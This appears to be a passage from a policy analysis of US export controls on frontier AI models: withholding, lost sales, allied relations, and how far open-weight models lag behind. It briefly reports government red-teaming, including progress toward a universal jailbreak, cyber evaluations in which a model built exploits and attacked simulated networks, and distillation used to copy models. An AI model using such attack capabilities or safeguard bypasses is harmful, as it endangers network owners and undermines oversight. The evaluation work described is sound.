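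The most serious drawback is that a ban on foreign nationals locks some of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it locks out most of them, and report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the June order did not cover. Still, losing even a tenth of its research staff could slow a developer more than withholding slows its rivals.

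Officials can avoid most of this damage. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a published, risk-based framework for vetting foreign employees with sensitive access. A week before the June letter, a presidential memorandum had directed security agencies to help companies vet personnel. But administration officials had also suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, and industry objections kept that idea out of the June executive order. Withholding would be much more likely to slow the United States if officials revived it.

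Chip controls are the closest test of whether denying a country technology slows it down, and people disagree about what they show. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the gap with China narrowed during three years of restrictions, perhaps because the restrictions forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. 80,000 Hours argues that the controls worked where governments enforced them, and that Chinese companies kept up by renting, smuggling and legally buying American chips and by distilling American models. The second account explains more of the evidence, since Chinese developers still depend heavily on American chips. It also suggests that Chinese companies would get around a ban on model access in much the same ways.

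### Unreleased models and stolen weights

An export ban can withhold only models that developers offer abroad, and they may stop offering their best. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. If progress is fast, a developer might gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it. By the time it offered that model abroad, the developer might already have a successor, and an export ban would come too late to protect much.

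Competition, however, pushes developers to release their models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic put Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on sale on 9 November. Companies with large computing bills cannot keep everything to themselves for long. But the objection is largely right about the fastest scenarios. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, foreign customers can't use them and the government doesn't need an export ban. It still needs to know what those models can do and whether they are secure.

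Security is the harder problem, because even a perfectly enforced ban would fail if the weights were stolen. Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month, partly to protect its weights. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company can verify the delay.

Defenders of withholding can reply that a stolen model still needs many chips to run, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The thief also gets only one model, not its successors. This is a good answer if the thief is a small country or a criminal gang. But China has enough computing power to use a stolen model for its own research, and it is the rival that most supporters of withholding have in mind. If Chinese spies had the weights, a ban would keep the model from foreign customers such as a bank in Osaka, but not from China.

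The case for withholding therefore depends most on whether foreign access passes on a substantial part of the lead. Noisy signals and lost sales reduce the gain from withholding, but if the lead escapes anyway through theft or departing staff, there is little left to gain. In the earlier numerical example, the option was no longer worth keeping once less than half of the advantage could be saved. A government that wants this option in case progress is fast should probably spend on protecting model weights first.

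### Racing and retaliation

Even a ban that protected the lead could make a rival more dangerous. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that China is sprinting towards human-level AI. After Washington approved some exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. If they are right, an abrupt ban might convince a government that has been content with wide adoption of AI that it has to catch up. A less reassuring explanation for Beijing's response to the H200 is that it already expects to be cut off and is preparing for it. In that case a ban would provoke less of a reaction, because China has already begun to respond.

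China could also retaliate outside AI. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. Schneider thinks fear of losing them already makes the Trump administration reluctant to impose new controls. He suggests that controls written by Congress would be easier to defend in negotiations, since the president could say that he had no power to lift them.

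McGuire expects a tiered system to emerge anyway, in which the US government and leading American companies get access first, then other companies, then close allies. A rival may well tolerate a gradual, predictable system better than a sudden restriction imposed by letter on a Friday evening.

However, waiting for a clear signal makes the provocation worse. If Washington sells freely until it believes a decisive moment has arrived and then cuts off Chinese developers overnight, Beijing learns from the ban that the moment has arrived. A routine delay for Chinese developers, adopted before any alarm, would reveal much less, but it would mean withholding a little all the time, including in years when progress turned out to be slow.

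## What withholding costs in sales and alliances if progress is slow

If progress is slow, a government gains almost nothing by withholding its best models, and doing so still hurts sales and alliances. The extent of the harm depends on who loses access. Withholding the newest models from Chinese developers would sacrifice few sales, because Anthropic and OpenAI already decline to serve customers in China. An order like the one of June 2026, which also covered Japan, France and Canada, puts far more sales at risk, along with relations with allies.

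### Lost sales

An estimate of lost sales starts with the share of revenue a developer earns abroad. Usage figures are a poor guide to that share. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, but many consumers pay nothing, while one American bank may spend millions of dollars a year. The foreign share of revenue could be much lower than 80 percent, so the table below uses three assumed values.

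The developer in the table earns $50 billion a year, about as much as the largest American developers in mid-2026. If 40 percent of that comes from abroad, the developer would lose about $1 billion by stopping all foreign sales for 18 days ($50 billion × 0.4 × 18/365), and $10 billion by stopping them for six months. A ban on only the newest models costs less, because foreign customers can keep paying for older ones, so the table also shows the loss if a quarter of foreign revenue stops.

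| Foreign share of revenue (assumed) | 18 days, all foreign sales stop | 18 days, a quarter stops | Six months, all foreign sales stop | Six months, a quarter stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.5 billion | $0.12 billion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 40% | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 60% | $1.5 billion | $0.37 billion | $15 billion | $3.75 billion |

The June order probably cost Anthropic no more in foreign sales than the lower 18-day figures. Isaacus' *Our response to the US ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a statement by a legal AI company, predicted that few users would notice, because Fable had been on sale for three days and only selected partners had Mythos. If the same order had come six months later, it would have hurt much more, because customers would have built products on both models.

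In April 2025 the Commerce Department abruptly told Nvidia, by private letter, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, National Law Review reports, and the department reversed its decision that July. Much of the charge was for chips and components that Nvidia could not easily sell to anyone else. A developer of hosted models has no such stock, and it can use its idle computers to serve other customers if there are customers waiting.

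A developer loses more money when customers leave for good than when sales stop briefly. If the developer in the example earns $20 billion a year abroad and loses 5 percent of that for three years, it loses $3 billion, about three times what it would lose by stopping all foreign sales for 18 days.

When an export order stops one American developer from making a sale, another American developer may make it instead. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), argues that the June order gave OpenAI an advantage, because its GPT-5.5 stayed on sale and had broadly similar cyber abilities. A French bank that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI was still buying from an American company. The United States loses the sale only if the bank chooses a foreign supplier or runs an open-weight model itself. That becomes more likely if an order covers every American developer,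 or if an order against one of them makes customers distrust them all.

Lost foreign sales also leave less money for the next model. Training costs the same whether the developer sells the model in one country or a hundred, so each foreign sale helps cover that cost. If running the model uses up half of sales revenue, losing $10 billion in sales leaves $5 billion less for research and training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of keeping up with the frontier at least doubles every year and may more than triple, so even flat sales would cover a smaller share of it each year.

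Investors cover much of the cost for now. Chicago Policy Review puts private investment in American AI companies at nearly $286 billion in 2025. But investors are counting on future sales, including foreign ones. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warned that Anthropic's stock market listing could suffer if the company could not sell its top models abroad, or if identity checks put off Americans.

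### What customers did after June

National Law Review reported in July that Chinese models handled roughly 61 percent of the tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. This figure can't show a mass departure from American suppliers, because it describes the middle of 2026 rather than the change after 12 June, and because some of the users are American.

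OpenRouter also attracts the customers who find switching easiest, since they can change models by editing a line of code. A large bank is more likely to buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company such as Amazon, and the figure excludes that use. The figure also counts tokens, not revenue. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much per token as American ones, their 61 percent of the tokens would bring in only about 14 percent of the revenue.

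James Lewis, writing for CEPA, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers and that China already has the larger share of the global AI market. He gives no figures for either claim. The second is hard to believe if it refers to revenue, though it may be true by some measures of use.

Some foreign projects had chosen Chinese models well before the order, so they were not reacting to the events of June. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base. Both probably wanted weights that their engineers could adapt. National Law Review reports that more than a third of the sovereign projects built on open models use American ones, so countries that want a national model don't always give up American technology.

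American developers' revenue kept growing after June, which rules out a sudden collapse in foreign demand but not a substantial loss. Suppose a developer's foreign sales would have doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion in a year, but reach only $34 billion because some customers no longer trust the supply. The developer has lost $6 billion in sales but can still report 70 percent growth. Customers on annual contracts may also keep paying for months after deciding to leave, and strong sales at home can hide weak ones abroad.

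A better test would compare Anthropic's growth in Europe and Japan with its growth in the United States, before and after the order. If customers left because of the order, the gap in growth should be widest among those an interruption would harm most, such as hospitals, banks and ministries.

### The G7 and the trusted partners

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France a few days after the order. Over lunch with President Trump and the heads of several AI companies, President Emmanuel Macron warned of the danger if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to National Law Review, he thought this would hurt both the economies building on American AI and the American companies. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he also said nobody would buy American AI if they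 feared losing it at any moment.

The later sales show that this was an exaggeration. Macron also had a domestic industry to promote, and he promised it more money in case cooperation failed. But he did not object to all control. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he criticised the order as "strictly nationalist" but thought it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger of frontier models. He also wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments, so he accepted some withholding as long as France was not denied access.

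The G7 summit discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the most advanced American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that these partners could be countries or companies, and that they would use the models to improve their cyber defences. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, said that sharing was in the "mutual interest" because the two sides' financial systems are connected. For example, a weakness in a German bank's software can become a problem for a bank in New York.

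It is unclear whether this was an American offer or a European request. Marta Granados Hernández, in another article for CEPA, writes that Lutnick proposed at the summit to give trusted partners privileged access. Other accounts describe a proposal under discussion among the G7 or a plea from Macron. Granados Hernández warns that Washington could remove such access at will, with allies competing for a place on the list.

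Nobody at Evian made a commitment on access. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The partners that got Mythos 5 back in late June were American institutions, and Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September to American organisations only.

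### Britain's testers

Britain had more reason than most countries to expect an exception, because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, usually before release, under voluntary arrangements with developers. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Fable and Mythos.

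The institute did not get Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said the government wanted to secure American systems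 before sharing the models with partners. The official called this the policy for every new frontier model. The early test of Astra is hard to reconcile with that policy, unless American agencies had already finished with the model.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that Britain had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to models before their release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the speech from the government's website. Named British officials have confirmed both the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 and the later testing, but the White House request is less certain because the officials who described it spoke anonymously.

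Narayan mentioned talks with Washington but announced no binding agreement. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he warned that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A South Korean official told MLex that American influence over the release of models such as Mythos had made the leading national AI safety institutes uneasy.

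The United States also loses by excluding allied testers. Britain's testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable before its launch and assessed Kimi K3 jointly with American officials in July. The loss is small if American agencies get a first look that delays such tests by a few weeks. If the exclusion became permanent, developers would lose some of the people best able to find faults in their models.

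### The San Francisco Declaration

Britain joined the United States and eight other countries in signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The others were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI.

The signatories declare that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text, in which sensitive technologies include software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile power a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups, with five proposed subjects including wider adoption of AI, supply chain cooperation and security.

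The text does not guarantee anyone access to a model, require notice before a withdrawal or provide for compensation afterwards. The closest it comes to promising access is a line in the preamble that recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The bank in Osaka therefore has no more right to the next American model than it had on 12 June. The Japanese government has endorsed a duty to guard the technology, in terms too general to enforce, but has received no promise of supply in return.

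The signatures are some evidence that the June order did no lasting damage to alliances. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain all joined an American security initiative five months later, Australia even after *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) had asked its government to respond to the order. But signing required very little of them. No EU member was among the first signatories, although Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within a week.

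China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI (quoted in VOA, 2026). It can make that argument more persuasively to a country that Washington has recently cut off.

Withholding models could also weaken allies' cooperation on chip controls. The Netherlands and Japan build machines for making advanced chips, and American controls on China depend on both governments restricting sales of those machines. Granados Hernández reports that both were already angry about a bill in Congress to extend American restrictions on such equipment. If a quarrel over models led either government to enforce its own controls less strictly, China could get better chips, and that might help it more than losing access to an American model would hurt it. This risk also exists if progress is fast.

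### Galileo as a test

Europe's Galileo satellite system suggests that the mere power to deny a technology can drive allies to build their own. European governments approved money to develop Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. GPS was free and worked well, and Washington had urged them not to build a competitor. They went ahead partly because the American military could still restrict the signal.

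Europeans also built Galileo to bring contracts to their aerospace companies and to have a navigation system under civilian control. Only part of the spending can therefore be attributed to distrust.

Ending dependence on a foreign supplier can also take a long time. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began its first services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after its funding was approved, and Europeans relied on GPS throughout. Most new phones now use both systems, so the United States has kept its users but lost much of its power to deny them navigation. It lost no sales because GPS is free, whereas an AI company loses revenue when a customer starts dividing its work between two suppliers.

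An equivalent to a frontier model is harder to sustain than a satellite navigation system, because a navigation satellite works for a decade or more but a frontier model falls behind within about a year. A country therefore has to keep paying for new models. Chicago Policy Review doubts that Europe could do this, because it lacks a unified capital market, cheap energy and cloud companies of American size. Britain has set aside £1.6 billion for its own AI firms and hardware, which is less than 1 percent of private investment in American AI companies in 2025.

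Britain's experience with Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, shows that an excluded ally will not necessarily build a substitute. After the Brexit vote, the EU refused to let Britain keep its full role in the system's most secure service. In 2018 the British government committed £92 million to study building its own system, but it dropped the plan in 2020 because of the likely cost. An ally that cannot afford a substitute may remain a partner, but with less goodwill than before.

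AI customers can end their dependence on America faster than European governments could in 2002, because Chinese models are already available. Chicago Policy Review argues that switching to them would create a deeper dependence on China. European leaders seem to agree, since most ask for better access to American models while paying for local ones. But a company in Jakarta may care more about price than about which country it depends on.

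The push for independence was also under way before June. The British technology ministry, DSIT, made the case in April in a release titled *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, and the European Commission had presented its plans for technological sovereignty earlier in June. A Commission spokesman said that the Anthropic case "further underlines" the need for them. The order probably gave supporters of independence a much better argument for a policy they already wanted.

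### Known limits and sudden ones

Lewis argues that misapplied export controls encourage foreign competitors, and that this is the most likely result of the June order. He thinks Europe cannot offer customers an alternative, which leaves China. He also doubts that the United States had a unique capability that needed protecting, because several other countries are nearly as good at hacking, and China says it has programs that find software flaws about as well as Mythos does. Reinsch, in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, makes a similar case using the analogy of a marathon, which a runner can win only by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and he prefers running faster.

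Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objects more to the reversals, which it says undercut global efforts to make AI safe. If volatility is the problem, a government could still withhold a model occasionally, provided its allies know the rules. But better procedure won't help if Lewis and Reinsch are right that denial does not work.

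Defenders of withholding can point out that allies have long accepted limits on dangerous goods. More than forty countries, most of them friendly to the United States, coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Japan bought the F-35 after Congress refused it the F-22, and the alliance survived. Even in June, not all Europeans blamed Washington. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, told Politico that American officials "were pushed and forced to take action" because Anthropic had advertised its models as very good at finding software flaws.

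Publishing export rules spares allies a surprise, but the rules may still be too vague, or allies may resent how they are ranked. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control software for breaking into computers. Cody recounts that the definitions were so vague that they also covered legitimate security testing, and that after protests the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule to implement the controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was public and detailed, but the European Commission objected the day it appeared because it put some EU members in a lower group than others.

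The Wassenaar countries negotiate their lists together, while the United States wrote both the Diffusion Rule and the June letter alone. Consultation may therefore matter as much as publication, and it was missing even within the American government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). If the State Department had to comment before an order covered allies, its officials would at least have asked about Japan. Their review need not take longer than a day in an emergency.

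### Promises that leave room to withhold

Publishing criteria is probably the easiest way to reassure customers. Before the June order, the trade association NFTC (2025) was asking for timely and predictable licensing because it thought this would build trust in American technology and demand for it. Officials can publish the kinds of ability that concern them and keep the exact tests secret, since clear thresholds might tempt a developer to keep a model just below them.

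Notice periods help customers but make withholding less effective, because foreigners can go on copying a model until the period ends. The government could reduce this copying by giving notice only to existing customers and limiting them to their usual volume. A water company in Lyon would then have three months to move its systems elsewhere, but a Chinese developer could not open a hundred accounts on the day of the announcement.

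Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. They note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the two Anthropic models in June and had no contractual remedy. The easiest guarantee for Washington to give allies would be access to a hosted American model at least as good as the best one anyone can download. This would give up almost none of the American lead, because foreigners could already download a model that good.

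A government that promised never to revoke any model from anyone would lose the option to withhold, but it can make that promise to some customers and still keep the option for the rest. In the earlier numerical example, cutting off all foreigners in a fast world saved 14 and lost 5 in sales, and with a one in five chance of a fast world the option was worth 1.8. Now suppose that allies account for 3 of the 5 in sales but only 2 of the 14, since few of them pass anything on to a rival. Cutting off everyone else saves 12 and loses 2, a net gain of 10, so the option is worth 2. The government does slightly better by never cutting off its allies, so it loses nothing by promising not to.

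The result changes if rivals can reach the model through allied countries. Suppose allied access accounts for 6 of the 14. If the government has promised to spare its allies, withholding saves 8 and loses 2, and the option is worth only 1.2. The promise then lowers the option's value by 0.6, and is worth making only if it reduces the cost of selling on revocable terms by more than that.

This is why the duties allies accept in return matter. If they check who their customers are, report misuse and stop companies from passing access on to China, less of the lead is lost through them, and Washington can safely promise them more. Chicago Policy Review proposes duties of this kind for allies with better access. The San Francisco working groups might be a place to negotiate them, though the declaration doesn't assign the groups that task.

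Washington could also promise compensation instead of permanent access. If it had to pay foreign customers 3 whenever it cut them off, the net gain from withholding in a fast world would fall from 9 to 6, and the value of the option from 1.8 to 1.2. Washington would still use the option in a real emergency, but the loss from a false alarm in a slow world would rise from 5 to 8, so officials would have more reason to check their evidence first.

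A developer can't give these guarantees alone, because its contracts don't override an export order. The government would have to write them into regulations, an agreement with allies or a statute. A regulation would be quick to adopt, but the next administration could change it. Congress could make the guarantees harder to break, for example by requiring a public finding of danger before any order covers an ally.

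Even then, allies would expect Washington to break the promise if it believed a decisive lead was at stake. The promise would still protect them against an order like the one in June, when the danger was disputed and the government found a remedy within three weeks. If progress is slow, allies have more to fear from that kind of order.

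## How rival open-weight models limit the option

Withholding a model works only until foreigners can download an adequate substitute. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese developers such as Z.ai (Zhipu), Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so these companies strongly influence how much the American option is worth. The time by which their best models lag behind the frontier roughly limits how long a ban can matter.

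Rival open-weight models limit the option most when Washington acts late. Suppose officials withdraw an American model from foreigners three months after it went on sale. The ban then denies foreigners that level of ability for about one more month if open-weight models trail by four months, or about five more if they trail by eight.

If every new frontier model were withheld from export, foreigners could still use the latest open-weight release. They would stay roughly as far behind the frontier as open models are now, unless the ban also slowed the open developers.

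### Measurements of the lag in 2026

On 29 May Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score per model. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The test was generous to open models, because Epoch counted one as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of recalculations from resampled results. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Epoch thinks its method probably understates the lag, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American developers don't always release their best models.

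The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, the model appeared to match American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper gave a larger gap of three to six months, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. CAISI's result deserves more weight than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and two of them were not public.

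CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged the model, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for cyber the same month. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for the open models of January to September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had it attack simulated networks.

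| Measured by | Published | Open-weight models | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 1 May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 29 May | Best available each day | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI | 8 July | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | 8 July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |

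On 16 October, Epoch AI published a newer cyber estimate, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, which placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that tighter chip controls and defences against distillation could widen the overall gap to nine months, but it gives no calculation for this projection.

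These figures do not show a trend, because the testers used different models, tasks and standards for what counts as being level. CAISI and the British institute also compared release dates, while Epoch averaged the lag over every day, including the weeks before an ageing open model was replaced. If a new open model appears every six months and is four months behind on arrival, the lag will grow to ten months just before the next one arrives, and will average seven months.

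All the measurements show the age of the American model that an open model has just matched, but an official deciding on a ban needs to know how long today's American model will stay unmatched. The British institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Large gaps on some tasks and none on others

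A single lag also hides large differences between kinds of work. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show this clearly. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
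| Turning browser flaws into working attacks | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

A tutoring company in Jakarta would lose almost nothing by switching from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.2 for competition mathematics, but a bank in Warsaw would lose a great deal by making the same switch for moving old software to a new language. The models score almost equally in mathematics partly because the tests are easy, and a test on which every model scores close to 100 can't show which is best. That doesn't matter to a buyer whose work is no harder than the test.

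The gap also seems to grow with the length of the task. In the British tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on short cyber tasks, but on a long simulated attack it matched only a nearly seven-month-old one. The institute treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

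Withholding a whole model therefore protects some abilities for many months and others not at all. The case for withholding is strongest when open models are far behind on the ability a government fears. In July 2026, this was true of the most difficult hacking work.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights within eleven days. Before then, British and American government testers used two tests to examine its cyber ability, and on 23 July they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

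ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the 41 browser flaws mentioned earlier, all in Chrome's V8 engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice, which would let an attacker take over the target.

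Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage.

In the other test, The Last Ones, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. The model starts with access to the network. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

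| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 fully succeeded in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again. The British institute estimated that a full run of GLM-5.2 on this network would cost about $46 at advertised prices. If Kimi K3 costs about the same, ten attempts would cost less than $500. On a real network, the failed attempts would probably set off alarms, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for noisy behaviour. Its designers had also deliberately left a path through it.

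The testers also call the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only some of their usual tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wide. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, unlike those around the American models, but it still attempted every attack. Anyone with the weights can usually remove such safeguards.

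Kimi K3 also looks weaker against the very best models than it would against the models most people can use. Opus 4.8, which handles cybersecurity requests for Fable 5's users, scored 38 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests. That was only six points above Kimi K3, though the two scores come from different reports, and GLM-5.2's score differed by almost three points between them.

Three months later, on 29 October, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It succeeded on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. The result isn't directly comparable with Kimi K3's zero out of 41, because that test used V8 rather than Firefox. But it suggests that a ban adopted in July to keep this kind of attack out of foreign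 hands would have lost much of its value by the end of October.

### Distillation and chips

Open-weight developers can keep the lag short by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had stopped distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture.

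Both sides have an interest in their version, and the test scores don't show which is right. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at exploits. That is plausible, because American providers filter answers about hacking, which leaves less to copy. But the scores would look the same if Moonshot had put little effort into training the model to hack.

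American developers now make their models harder to copy by hiding the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences again in October. If distillation closes about half the gap, as estimated, perfect defences could eventually double a six-month lag to twelve months. Actual defences will do less, since rival developers can open accounts under other names and keep the answers they already have.

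Withholding a model helps prevent rivals from distilling it, so a ban can lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up, which limits how long the ban is useful. Most of that benefit comes from keeping Chinese developers out. Banning other users, such as a hospital in Peru, helps prevent distillation only if someone is using their accounts as a front.

Limits on access to chips take longer to have an effect. Kyle Chan, whose congressional testimony compared the two countries' strategies, told VOA that distillation mostly helps with post-training, the later stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. Limits on computing power would do more harm to the large training runs that give a new flagship model its basic abilities. Chip controls should therefore delay the next generation of models, while defences against distillation should delay the next update.

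Some delays may already have begun. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but sources told Reuters that the model was behind schedule and that the November chip rule could push its release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the interval between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. If each release still arrived four months behind the frontier, doubling the interval from six months to a year would raise the average lag from seven months to ten. But several developers release models at different times, so one company's delay matters less if another fills the gap.

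Chinese developers do not all depend on foreign data centres to the same extent. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them most, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the lag may shrink again, and the United States will have lost one way to lengthen it.

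### Running a very large model

Running a free model still requires expensive hardware. The largest open models now have more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and the computers running it must hold all of it in fast memory.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's newest chip, the Rubin R200, has 288 gigabytes of memory, and Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will have 144. Just holding the model in memory would therefore take ten Rubins or twenty Ascends. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality. Conversations need additional memory, and serving thousands of people at once takes many more chips.

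Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each word, a design called mixture of experts. This requires less computation but no less memory, because the model may need any part of its weights for the next word.

Most individuals and small firms therefore can't afford to run the best open models, though a bank, a ministry or a criminal group with money easily could. Smaller models run on much cheaper machines but are far weaker. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, Tom's Hardware lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, at 47. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can run locally, scores 20.

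Buyers can use an open-weight model without owning the hardware to run it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets other companies host the model, TechInformed reports, so a water company in Lyon can pay a European cloud provider to run it. For most buyers, the substitute for a withheld American model is therefore another hosted service, one that no developer can withdraw.

### What an ordinary foreign buyer would choose

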